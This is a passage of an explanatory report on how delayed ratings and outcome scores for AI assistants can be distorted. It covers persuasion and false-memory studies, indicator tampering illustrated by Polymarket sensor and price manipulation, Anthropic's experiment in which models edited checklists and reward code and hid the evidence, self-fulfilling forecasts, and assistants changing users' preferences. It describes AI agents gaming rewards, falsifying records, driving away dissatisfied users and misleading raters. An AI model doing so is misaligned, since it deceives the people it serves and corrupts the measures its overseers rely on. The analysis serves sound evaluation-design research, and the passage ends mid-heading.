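Some changes last for weeks or months. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect had not faded two months later. In Becker (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements, and the shifts had grown two weeks later. With so few people, this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

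Perhaps a decisive fact settles most people's view of a single event, while news and friends keep prompting them to reconsider a political question. *Just the Facts* (2026) gives some support to the first half of this explanation. Chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs much less when researchers told them to persuade without facts and evidence, and larger reductions were associated with factual argument, not with rapport or storytelling. If this carries over to ratings, an assistant that gives a customer a plausible technical reason for a fault could leave a more lasting impression than one that only flatters them.

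### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

An assistant in daily use can renew a small shift in a person's views before it fades. Kalla (2026) tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One randomly chosen group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

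Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Gauthier and colleagues measured a shift of 0.12 standard deviations when they switched people to X's algorithmic feed, more than three times the stealth effect, though the two experiments asked about different issues.

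Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Reports from real campaigns support this. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one 2026 US midterm campaign replied to its AI chatbot's text messages. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks it is harder to get someone's attention than to persuade them once they are listening.

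The stealth chatbot achieved very little even though it had people's attention, as an assistant waiting for a delayed rating also does. A more likely limit than attention is that the policy had to come up on its own, and most people presumably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. An assistant's own work comes up whenever they use it. People also tend to have views about economic policy before anyone argues with them, but almost none about whether a roofer fitted the flashing properly. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a slow drift in political opinions, but much weaker evidence about what people come to believe about the assistant itself.

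A shift of 0.034 standard deviations could still decide the result of a release test. A developer could detect the larger shift on X with 1,100 ratings of each version, but detecting this one equally reliably would take about 13,600. The developer of a popular chatbot could easily collect that many.

The persuasive chatbots in these experiments also had instructions to persuade. Training on ratings involves no such instruction, though models trained to please simulated users learned to talk some of them into harmful choices. The evidence on uninstructed models is mixed. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), telling a model to argue for a side made it much more persuasive, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that people's opinions shifted in spoken conversations even when the model had no instruction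 to persuade them. The shift was larger among people who initially disagreed with the model.

### False beliefs and favourable ratings

The judgement that matters in delayed evaluation is the person's opinion of the assistant, and opinions on policy are only a stand-in for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured both what people believed and what they thought of the chatbot. They asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6.

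The people whom the chatbot had argued into a theory also rated it more highly than those it had argued out of one. They gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84. They also said they had learned more from it and found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. A second experiment, with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, produced similar differences. A developer who saw only the ratings would therefore have preferred the chatbot that misled people. Some of the difference may simply be because people like being agreed with, since they had picked theories they already half believed.

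After collecting the ratings, the researchers told misled participants what had happened and gave them a second conversation that rebutted the false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level. Because the correction came immediately, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, or whether the chatbot would have kept its good ratings.

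A delayed rating relies on the outcome to correct the rater's judgment. That can work when a new roof leaks and a second roofer explains why. It is less likely to work if the first roofer has told the owners that every new roof leaks in its first winter, because the leak then seems to confirm what they were told.

Telling the model to be truthful only partly helped. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its arguments for conspiracy theories still raised belief in them by 4.6 points. The model had selected suggestive facts and left out their context, a practice known as paltering. In a later experiment with four newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, but the other three raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

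Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to influence in either direction, and frequent users were harder to influence. Months of using an assistant could therefore make a customer more or less open to its influence. The experiments compared different people at one point in time, so they can't show which effect would be stronger.

### What people remember when they give the rating

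Someone rating six weeks of service works from memory, which gives some moments far more weight than others. The best-known evidence is a 1996 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier. Patients having a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that was often painful then, reported their pain every minute and afterwards judged how bad it had been as a whole. Their judgements closely followed the worst moment and the last few minutes, while the length of the procedure made little difference.

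This pattern is called the peak-end rule. In a rough version, remembered pain is the average of the pain at the worst moment and the pain at the end. If a patient's pain peaks at 8 out of 10 and the procedure stops at 7, the remembered pain is 7.5. If the doctor continues for a few minutes at a milder level and stops at 3, the remembered pain is 5.5, even though the patient has suffered more in total.

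*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. These patients rated the final moments as less painful than the others did (1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5) and the whole experience as less unpleasant (4.4, compared with 4.9). They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy in the following years.

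The difference in the overall rating is modest, but nobody had to persuade these patients of anything. An assistant often controls how a job ends. After six weeks of late deliveries and wrong parts, it could send an apology and a small refund the day before the survey arrives, and that one day would count for far more than one forty-second of the rating. The rule is less certain to apply to a service that lasts for weeks, since the trial concerned a single short procedure.

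A chatbot can also change what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then asked most of them questions about it, some of which contained false details. A chatbot built on a language model questioned one group, confirming their wrong answers and elaborating on them. This group formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a written survey.

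The researchers tested everyone again after a week. The number of false memories from the chatbot had not fallen, and people were still more confident in them than the control group was in theirs. A week is short compared with the delays developers are considering, but an opinion changed by persuasion would already be fading by then.

People may form false memories even of things they have only read about. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some of them then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A chatbot that slipped in false details caused more false memories than a summary with false details did.

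The chatbots in both experiments were designed to mislead people, so the results show what is possible, not how often it happens. But an assistant that handles someone's orders has many innocent-looking occasions to restate their request, for example in an order summary that leaves out 8K.

### Dependence and lost comparisons

A change in circumstances can raise a rating even when the person's preferences, beliefs and memories stay the same. Suppose a small firm lets an assistant run its bookkeeping for a year, and by the end nobody there knows how the accounts work. When asked to rate the assistant, the owner compares it with having no bookkeeper at all and rates it highly. A year earlier, the owner would have compared it with the bookkeeper who had just retired.

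This sort of dependence can develop through use alone. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people with daily surveys while they used language models with different kinds of personalisation. Sustained exposure affected how close people felt to the system, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Some of this effect may be deserved, because people also get better at using a tool. A rating taken after two months reflects both the quality of the help and the contact itself, and the rating alone can't show how much each contributed.

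The same study found that asking AI for advice could affect how willing people said they were to ask other people. If an assistant's users consult friends and professionals less, they lose second opinions that might have exposed its mistakes. For example, the participant in the browser study who had passed on an outdated workplace policy learned of the mistake only from a colleague.

### Who is still there to answer

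If unhappy people are more likely to leave before the rating, the average goes up although nobody has changed their mind. Let $r$ be the rating a person would give, and let $a$ be 1 if they answer the survey and 0 if they don't. The average among those who answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid a = 1] = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, a)}{P(a = 1)}.$$

The last term is the error. It is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied people answer equally often. It grows as satisfied people become more likely to answer than dissatisfied people, and the same covariance between answering and satisfaction produces a larger error when fewer people answer.

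Suppose an assistant has 1,000 customers, of whom 500 would give it 5 out of 5 and 500 would give it 2.

| Who answers the survey | Pleased customers answering | Displeased customers answering | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 3.5 |
| Fewer of the displeased | 450 | 150 | 4.25 |
| Hardly any of the displeased | 450 | 50 | 4.7 |

The assistant gives equally good service in all three rows. It gains 0.45 points between the second row and the third because another 100 displeased customers have gone. An agent trained on the average can therefore earn more reward by driving away people who are hard to please, for example by being slow or curt with anyone who complains. The recommender on the simulated news site could likewise raise its accuracy by driving away some of its readers.

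In the persuasion follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,782 of about 4,055 people (69%) responded. People who had talked to AI returned about as often as people who had talked to a human, so dropout probably did little to bias the comparison between the two groups, and the result held when the researchers adjusted for dropout. But these people had little reason to avoid a follow-up survey, whereas a customer who regrets an assistant's advice may have deleted the app before a survey arrives.

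### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for related patterns in ordinary use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or that their value judgements or actions depart from their own values. Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*. A conversation has this potential if the chatbot could distort the user's picture of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, or if the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot.

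A language model classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential of any one kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. This is a problem for delayed evaluation, because outcomes are much harder to check for relationships than for software.

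In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got thumbs-up more often than the average conversation, for all three kinds of potential. Replacing users with an AI judge might not help much, because on invented prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the higher score to the response with greater disempowerment potential.

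Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and often regretted it at once, feeling that the words weren't their own. In conversations with signs of regretted actions like these, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell below average. But it stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Some of these users had lost money or damaged relationships, and most still held the belief.

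This supports delaying ratings when the consequences reveal the mistake. For example, a sender can learn something from a partner's hurt reply that they could not learn from the draft. It also shows that consequences alone are not enough, because a person who believes in a plot against them can take a broken friendship as further proof. It is not clear that waiting longer would have lowered those ratings.

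The data can't show that any individual changed their mind, because nobody rated the same advice before and after acting on it. The comparison is between different people in different conversations. Users who press a feedback button may also differ from those who don't. The data don't show that Claude caused the beliefs either, since many users arrived with suspicions and asked it to confirm them. The classifier was also imprecise. Over 95% of its labels fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

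Regret was visible only if someone expressed it in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues point out that a person may act on advice, regret it and never come back to say so. The data would then contain only the person's initial approval.

Privacy rules limited the analysis to single chats, so the researchers also couldn't follow anyone over weeks. They found conversations in which users asked the chatbot about nearly every decision, dismissed therapy or family as useless, and worried about reaching their message limit. Most heavily reliant users still had some other support, though a substantial share seemed to have very little. The researchers couldn't tell from a single transcript whether the chatbot had replaced that support or people had turned to it because they had already lost that support.

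## How can an agent move the measure instead of the outcome?

Many delayed scores don't depend on anyone's opinion. A developer may count returned goods, read a temperature log, or check whether a predicted event took place. An agent may still be able to change the data behind such a score, such as the readings in the temperature log. How easily it can do so depends on how many sources the score uses and whether the agent knows when someone will read them.

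### Three ways to get a good reading

Suppose a landlord promises a caretaker a bonus if the flats are at 20°C at noon on 1 March, according to one thermostat in the hall. The caretaker could type "20" into the log, which falsifies the reading. They could also warm the thermostat with their hand, so that it correctly measures the air around it while the flats stay cold. Or they could run the boiler at full power from eleven until one, which would really make the flats warm at noon but leave the tenants with a large fuel bill and a cold evening.

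Only the false entry and the warm hand are indicator tampering, since both leave the flats cold. The burst of heating produces the outcome the landlord asked for, but in a way the landlord didn't want. A second thermometer in one of the flats would expose the warm hand, but it would also read warm during the burst of heating. To rule out the burst, the landlord has to ask for a better outcome, such as warm flats all winter at a reasonable cost.

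AI agents could use the same three methods:

| What the developer measures | Falsify the reading | Cause the reading locally | Produce the outcome by unwanted means |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast a website loads, using an automatic probe | Edit the probe's log | Send the probe a blank page | Speed up the site by switching off its security checks |
| How many customers are happy with a purchase, using returns | Leave returns out of the record | Make the return form so confusing that people give up | Pay unhappy customers more than the shop can afford |

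A known scoring date makes tampering easier because the false reading has to last only until someone takes it. The caretaker needs to warm the thermostat by hand for only a minute or two. If the landlord read it at a random moment during the winter, the caretaker would have to keep a hand on it until spring. Using a single thermostat also makes tampering easier, since no other reading contradicts the false one when the landlord works out the bonus, while honestly heating the building takes the same effort in every case.

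### Bets that settle on one source

Prediction markets show what people do when a single reading decides a payment. People in these markets buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the rules specify which source will settle the question. The cases below involve human bettors, so they are evidence about how easily someone can move a measure, not about how often an AI agent would try.

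Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win* reports that in April 2026 the prediction market Polymarket settled bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris using one sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April, the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes to 22°C, and it spiked again on the evening of 15 April. Both spikes set the high for the day, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), which adds that the airport needs these readings to operate safely.

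A daily maximum is unusually easy to move because it depends on a single reading. Readings that were 4°C too high for twelve minutes would raise the day's average by only about 0.03°C.

The evidence of tampering is strong, but no one has publicly established who did it or how. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a trader who bet $119 on the second spike, about 20 times their usual wager, and made a profit of $21,398. The trader later deleted their account. An analytics firm found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the rise. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a police complaint, which it told DL News was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor's data.

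The popular explanation, a battery-powered hairdryer, comes from speculation on web forums. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, note that the cause was unconfirmed. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. In July, France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, still said only that someone may have hacked the sensors, in its notice *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). No arrest or charge appears to have become public by early December 2026.

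Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, so it still relied on a single source. Mealha reports that Polymarket neither cancelled the settled contracts nor refunded the losing bets.

A false record can settle a bet too. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, publishes a map of the front lines in Ukraine, which Polymarket used to settle bets on the fighting. In November 2025 someone edited the map without authorisation, as ISW (2025) acknowledged. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* connects the edit to a bet on whether Russia would capture the city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The map showed a Russian advance, which disappeared from it after the bet resolved.

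ISW confirms the edit but doesn't name the person who made it or mention betting. It also places the edit at least half a day later than the other account does. If betting was the motive, the false advance had to stay on the map only until the bet resolved. ISW removed it before the next working day began, but a later correction doesn't change a score that someone has already computed from the record. ISW now posts a note on the map while edits are under way and another when they are final, so anyone who relies on the map can wait for the finished version.

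When a measure's only source is a person, such as a reporter whose article will settle a bet, a bettor may find it easiest to threaten or bribe that person. Indicator tampering then works through evaluator shaping, because the bettor changes the record by changing the incentives of the person who writes it.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), a study from Stanford University and Singapore Management University, has the best measurements of this kind of manipulation. It examines a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price after five minutes is at or above its opening level, and nothing otherwise. Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single reading of a Bitcoin price that the service Chainlink computes from many exchanges.

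A large order on Binance, the biggest exchange, can move the reading even when it combines prices from many exchanges, because traders quickly close price gaps between them. Someone who has bet on "up" and sees Bitcoin just short of its opening price can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push it over. They lose a little on that purchase when the price falls back, but collect a dollar on every contract they hold.

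The contract launched on 12 February 2026, so the researchers could compare trading on Binance before and after. In the ten seconds before each settlement, the net flow of orders rose by about 50%. The rise was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of cases where the bet was nearly even, when a small push matters most. About a quarter of the price movement in those close cases reversed within ten seconds after settlement. A price change caused by real news should last, so the reversal suggests that many of these trades carried no information.

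Dai and colleagues then took the 10% of five-minute periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, and classified them as manipulated. These periods fell disproportionately at night and on weekends, when fewer people trade and a given sum moves the price further. In normal periods, a side whose chance of winning was 90 to 100% just before the close lost 1% of the time. In manipulated periods, such a side lost 34% of the time when late trading went against it.

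The 34% figure probably overstates what deliberate manipulation achieved. The researchers selected these periods for their extreme late trading, and extreme trading moves prices whatever the motive. They also identified manipulators by their profits, without direct evidence of intent. Still, 821 of about 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and only broke even in the others, which is hard to explain by general trading skill. Hedging, in which a dealer trades Bitcoin to offset the risk of contracts already sold, is also a weak explanation, because the dealer has very little risk left to offset when one side is almost certain to win.

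Earlier research on prediction markets found manipulation mostly harmless because other traders corrected the odds. But contracts on elections or sport settle on events that traders usually can't control. Here the bettors moved the price that settled the bet, and a correction ten seconds later came too late to change how the bet settled.

In the researchers' model, a manipulator does best by pushing only some of the time. If pushes became routine, dealers would expect them and adjust their prices less in response to late orders. An AI agent whose judge learns from experience could face a similar trade-off. A low rate of tampering in tests might therefore be the rate that benefits the agent most, rather than a sign that it has little to gain.

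### Longer horizons and averaged readings

Polymarket also offered a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract with the same settlement rule. Late order flow rose by only about 7% around its settlements, with no detectable effect on the price. Dai and colleagues explain that a longer contract gives ordinary trading more time to move the price away from its opening level, so a push of a given size decides the result less often.

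If price changes follow a random walk, their typical size grows with the square root of time. The price is then about 1.7 times as spread out after fifteen minutes as after five, so the chance that it ends within a few dollars of the opening level is about 42% lower. There are also only a third as many settlements in a day. By this rough calculation, the number of close finishes per day falls by about 80%.

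The other remedy is to settle on an average. If a trader raises the price by $d$ dollars during the last $s$ seconds of an averaging window of $w$ seconds, the settlement price moves by

$$\Delta = d \cdot \frac{s}{w}.$$

Suppose Bitcoin would otherwise stay $10 below its opening price throughout the final minute. If a single reading at the end decides the bet, a trader can win by pushing the price up $10 at the last moment. If the average over those 60 seconds decides it, a ten-second push has to raise the price by $60. The trader could instead hold the price up by $10 for the whole minute, but would have to keep buying from everyone who wanted to sell at the inflated price.

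Polymarket began settling on averages on 7 August 2026 and used a 60-second window for the five-minute contract from 14 August. The signs of manipulation largely disappeared, and late pushes against the favoured side no longer won more often than in normal periods. The 921 accounts that met the study's test for manipulators had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods in the 79 days before the change. They made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers chose accounts that had been winning. But that choice doesn't affect the change in how often late pushes succeeded. The researchers found no sign that manipulators had started spreading their pushes over the full minute.

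Averaging works well here because every second of pushing costs money. It would also stop the caretaker from fooling the thermostat with a warm hand, because the hand would have to stay there for hours. It would not protect against false entries in the log, because a caretaker who can type one false number can type sixty. An AI agent that controls a record can likewise change many entries, so a longer averaging window mostly just gives it more of them to edit.

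A longer horizon also helps only against influence that fades. A push on the Bitcoin price starts to wear off within seconds, so only the end of the period matters to the manipulator. But a return that an assistant leaves out of the records on day 3 is still missing on day 60.

### An AI agent that edits the record

Anthropic demonstrated this early on, in the 2024 experiment where a model occasionally rewrote its own reward code. In one of the earlier training tasks, the model could alter a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. A checklist shows whether work is done, and changing it takes no technical skill.

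Models that had learned to flatter users also altered the checklist, without being trained to do so. After learning to alter it, they sometimes changed their own reward. In 7 of the 45 cases where a model changed its reward, it also edited a file that would have exposed the change. This would be a particular problem for delayed evaluation, because the agent's own files may be the only record of what happened by the time anyone computes the score.

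Adding training for harmless behaviour made no significant difference to the rate of tampering. Retraining the model not to flatter users reduced tampering substantially but not to zero. The researchers made tampering unusually easy for the model to discover by telling it that it was in training and giving it a private space for planning. They also used a model from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The order of events is still relevant, since the model first learned to please its judge and then went on to falsify a record.

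A developer can often prevent the simplest version by denying the agent access to the record. This is harder when the agent's job produces the record, as when a coding agent has to run the tests that measure its work.

### Forecasters trained on real events

In a pure form of delayed evaluation, some developers now train language models to forecast real events and reward them once the outcome is known. The agent searches for evidence on a question, such as whether a bill will pass by June, and gives a probability. The developer later scores the forecast, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores 0.04, and lower scores are better.

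*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that outcomes are a slow and noisy training signal. Forecasting questions often take weeks or months to resolve, and a badly reasoned forecast can be right by luck. In 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions, forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without.

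Chai and colleagues therefore trained a 35-billion-parameter model using a judge that did not see the outcome. The judge, another language model, scored each stage of the research on five points: the choice of searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities, and the notes carried forward. It gave −1 for serious faults such as invented facts, however good the rest was.

On 126 questions from Polymarket, the Brier score improved from 0.162 before this training to 0.147 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and 0.160 with another. The human benchmark on these questions was 0.134. On a second benchmark, the score improved from 0.192 to 0.151 and 0.176 respectively. With so few questions, the smaller gains could be due to chance, but the score improved in all four cases.

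This kind of training doesn't reward the agent for changing an event or its record, because neither affects the score. The drawback is that the judge again rates work by how it looks at the time, so a model could learn to write research notes that impress the judge. Chai and colleagues checked for this in the right way, by testing the trained models on real outcomes that the judge had never seen.

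Forecasters that do learn from outcomes also learn from errors in the source that records them. Suppose a model had given a 5% chance that Paris would reach 22°C on 15 April, and that the recorded temperature would have stayed below that without the spike. An accurate reading would have given the model a Brier score of 0.0025, but the spike worsened it to 0.9025. With enough such cases, the model would learn to predict tampering, which would improve its forecasts of the sensor's readings but make its forecasts of the actual weather less accurate.

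### When a forecast changes what happens

A forecaster can affect an event if someone acts on the forecast before the event is settled, or if it can act itself. A forecast that a company will go bankrupt may lead its lenders to pull out, though a forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather. An agent that can trade may be able to move a price it has predicted. The agents that Chai and colleagues trained could search the web and read pages but couldn't post or trade, so they had few ways to influence anything. A deployed assistant, by contrast, gives its forecasts to people who ask for them because they intend to act on them.

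Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a precise definition of a correct forecast in such cases. If $F$ is the forecast and $Y$ the outcome, $F$ is correct when

$$F = P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(F)).$$

The right-hand side is the probability of each outcome once someone has issued the forecast $F$. A correct forecast matches these probabilities, which it helps to determine.

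A self-fulfilling forecast makes itself correct, and a forecaster may have several to choose from. Suppose an assistant advises the customers of a struggling supplier. If it puts the chance of the supplier failing at 50%, most customers stay and the chance is 50%. If it says 90%, many of them leave and the chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are correct, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second. A forecaster trained on this score would learn to give the 90% forecast, and its good record would not show that it had made the supplier more likely to fail.

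Other forecasts make themselves wrong. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government introduces social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 50%. Distancing always works, and without it cases always surge. No forecast is correct, because any forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. The forecaster gets the best Brier score by saying exactly 50%, after which the government does nothing and cases surge.

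A conditional forecast is one way to avoid this problem. It gives a separate probability for each action the government might take. In this example, the correct forecast is a surge without distancing and no surge with it. The problem is then well-posed because the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision. Once that decision is fixed, the probability of a surge does not depend on the forecast.

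This separation fails if the forecaster can influence the outcome in another way. For example, an agent that predicts 20°C and then warms the thermostat makes its forecast come true without relying on anyone else's decision.

### Why an honest forecast can still score worse

Even with conditional forecasts, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false answer. A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score. The Brier score is proper when forecasts don't affect events, but Boeken and colleagues prove that classical proper scoring rules generally stop being proper when forecasts affect events.

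The reason is visible in the Brier score itself. If the forecast is $f$ and the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term measures the forecaster's error. The second measures how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster normally can't change. But a forecaster who influences the decision can lower the second term by steering people towards the action with the more predictable result.

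Suppose the chance of a surge is 95% without distancing and 50% with it, and the government picks the action with the lower forecast.

| Forecast without distancing | Forecast with distancing | What the government does | Real chance of a surge | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (true) | 50% (true) | Introduces distancing | 50% | 0.25 |
| 95% (true) | 99% (false) | Nothing | 95% | 0.0475 |

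The dishonest forecaster gets a much better score and nearly doubles the chance of a surge. The outcome doesn't expose the false number, because the government never tries distancing. Customers who take an assistant's advice also can't check how the rejected option would have turned out.

The forecast that gets tested can also be false. If the government instead introduced distancing whenever the forecast without it exceeded 90%, the forecaster would score best by reporting 90% when the true probability was 95%. The error adds only 0.0025 to the expected score, and it avoids distancing, which has the less predictable outcome.

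Boeken and colleagues propose two fixes. One is to reward the forecaster partly for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, and to add a suitably scaled proper score to keep the probabilities accurate. In the example, if few cases are worth 1 and a surge 0, the first part of the reward averages 0.5 for the honest forecast and 0.05 for the dishonest one. But this gives the forecaster a direct interest in which outcome is recorded, so it is safe only if the forecaster can't alter the record.

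The other repair is to score only the gap between the forecast $f$ and the probability $p$ that it brings about, leaving out the uncertainty of the event. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering people towards predictable results. For a yes-or-no event, two independent outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$ under the same conditions are enough to estimate the squared gap, because $(f-y_1)(f-y_2)$ averages $(f-p)^2$. A single outcome is not enough, so the method won't work for an election or one customer's choice of career, but it could work for advice that an assistant gives to thousands of similar customers.

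Some Covid forecasters avoided the problem by predicting only a short time ahead. A forecast takes effect through people, who need time to respond to it, and new policies could not change much that soon. The five-minute Bitcoin contract needed a longer period, because its manipulators acted in the last few seconds and more time let ordinary trading outweigh them.

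## When is it legitimate for an AI to change the person who judges it?

A good tutor changes what a pupil enjoys, and a good therapist changes how a client sees their own life. A manipulator changes people too, and in all three cases the person may be glad of the change. A developer therefore can't tell from a high rating given afterwards whether an AI acted like the tutor, the therapist or the manipulator. Researchers have tried two ways to distinguish them, choosing more carefully which version of the person does the scoring and looking at how the change came about.

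### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues open their paper on changing reward functions with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement does. She goes back to fast food and ends up truly content. She would then rate the assistant highly, even though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

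Alice's later wishes don't simply cancel her earlier one. Derek Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons* that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if they still feel like it by then. Alice's earlier wish clearly has no such condition, since she gave the instruction because she expected to weaken. But the instruction isn't binding for life. If her doctor cleared her to eat burgers a year later, it would be absurd for an assistant to keep refusing to order one.

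### Six more ways to choose the judge

Real-time reward and final reward both give the assistant credit for changing Alice. Carroll and colleagues compare them with six other objectives, each of which has a sensible rationale.

*Initial reward* scores everything by the preferences the person has at the start. Later preferences never count, so the agent seems to have no reason to change them. This is a problem when the person ought to change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose client, Charlie, begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on those early views will keep encouraging the patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them without the chatbot. They call this reward lock-in. Fitting a new reward model every few months might not help, because if the chatbot has kept Charlie's views the same, Charlie will give the same answers again.

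*Natural-shift reward* scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. This lets the standard change as the person grows, and the agent can't influence it. But a reader who had never seen clickbait would still trust headlines and would rate a misleading one highly. A system scored by this hypothetical reader's preferences keeps serving clickbait to the real reader, who stopped trusting it long ago. In Alice's case, the score would depend on how long her resolve would have lasted without the system. If she would have given up after a month, the rule scores the rest of the year by the preferences of an Alice who wants fast food.

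*Constrained reward* adds up real-time scores but allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been if the AI had done nothing. This rules out all influence, formally defined as a departure from that inaction baseline. It also rules out teaching, since a maths tutor is useless if pupils end up believing just what they would have believed anyway.

*Myopic reward* counts only the current step, as the person judges it now, so the agent gains nothing from changing the person in ways that only raise later ratings. It can still gain from flattery, which raises the current rating. Myopic reward is also hard to combine with delayed evaluation, because a rating given sixty days later falls outside a one-step horizon, and using that rating as a label for today's reply can make the agent optimize for long-term effects again.

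Under *privileged reward*, someone picks one version of the person to score everything, perhaps the person as they would be if calm and fully informed, and the system behaves well if they pick well. Carroll and colleagues test the idea with the example of Diana, who is tired while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. She wants no nudges when tired, but once energised she wants them, even for days when she is tired. Energised Diana looks like the better judge, but if tired Diana has a good reason to rest, the trainer is being paternalistic. An ideal Diana would be a safer choice, but she doesn't exist, so nobody can ask her what she wants.

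The last objective, *unambiguous desirability*, gives every version of the person a veto. A policy $\pi$ is allowed only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total score to expect from $\pi$ by the standards of cognitive state $\theta$, and $\Theta$ contains every state the person could reach. Among the allowed policies, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Each version compares only its own scores, so nobody has to add up the scores of different selves. The rule does permit some influence. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both of them, and the present Taylor, think that staying stuck is worst. An assistant may therefore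 talk Taylor into either career.

In most of Carroll and colleagues' other examples, the rule allows only inaction. The tired version of Diana, for instance, vetoes every nudge. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule for this, and the criticism is mostly fair, though Taylor's case shows that the rule sometimes allows action. The rule may also allow an assistant to do less as it becomes more able, because a more persuasive assistant can bring about more versions of a person, and each new version is another possible veto. That may be a reasonable precaution with an untested system, but it is strange as an account of legitimacy because it would restrict a gifted therapist more than a clumsy one.

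### The reluctant poet

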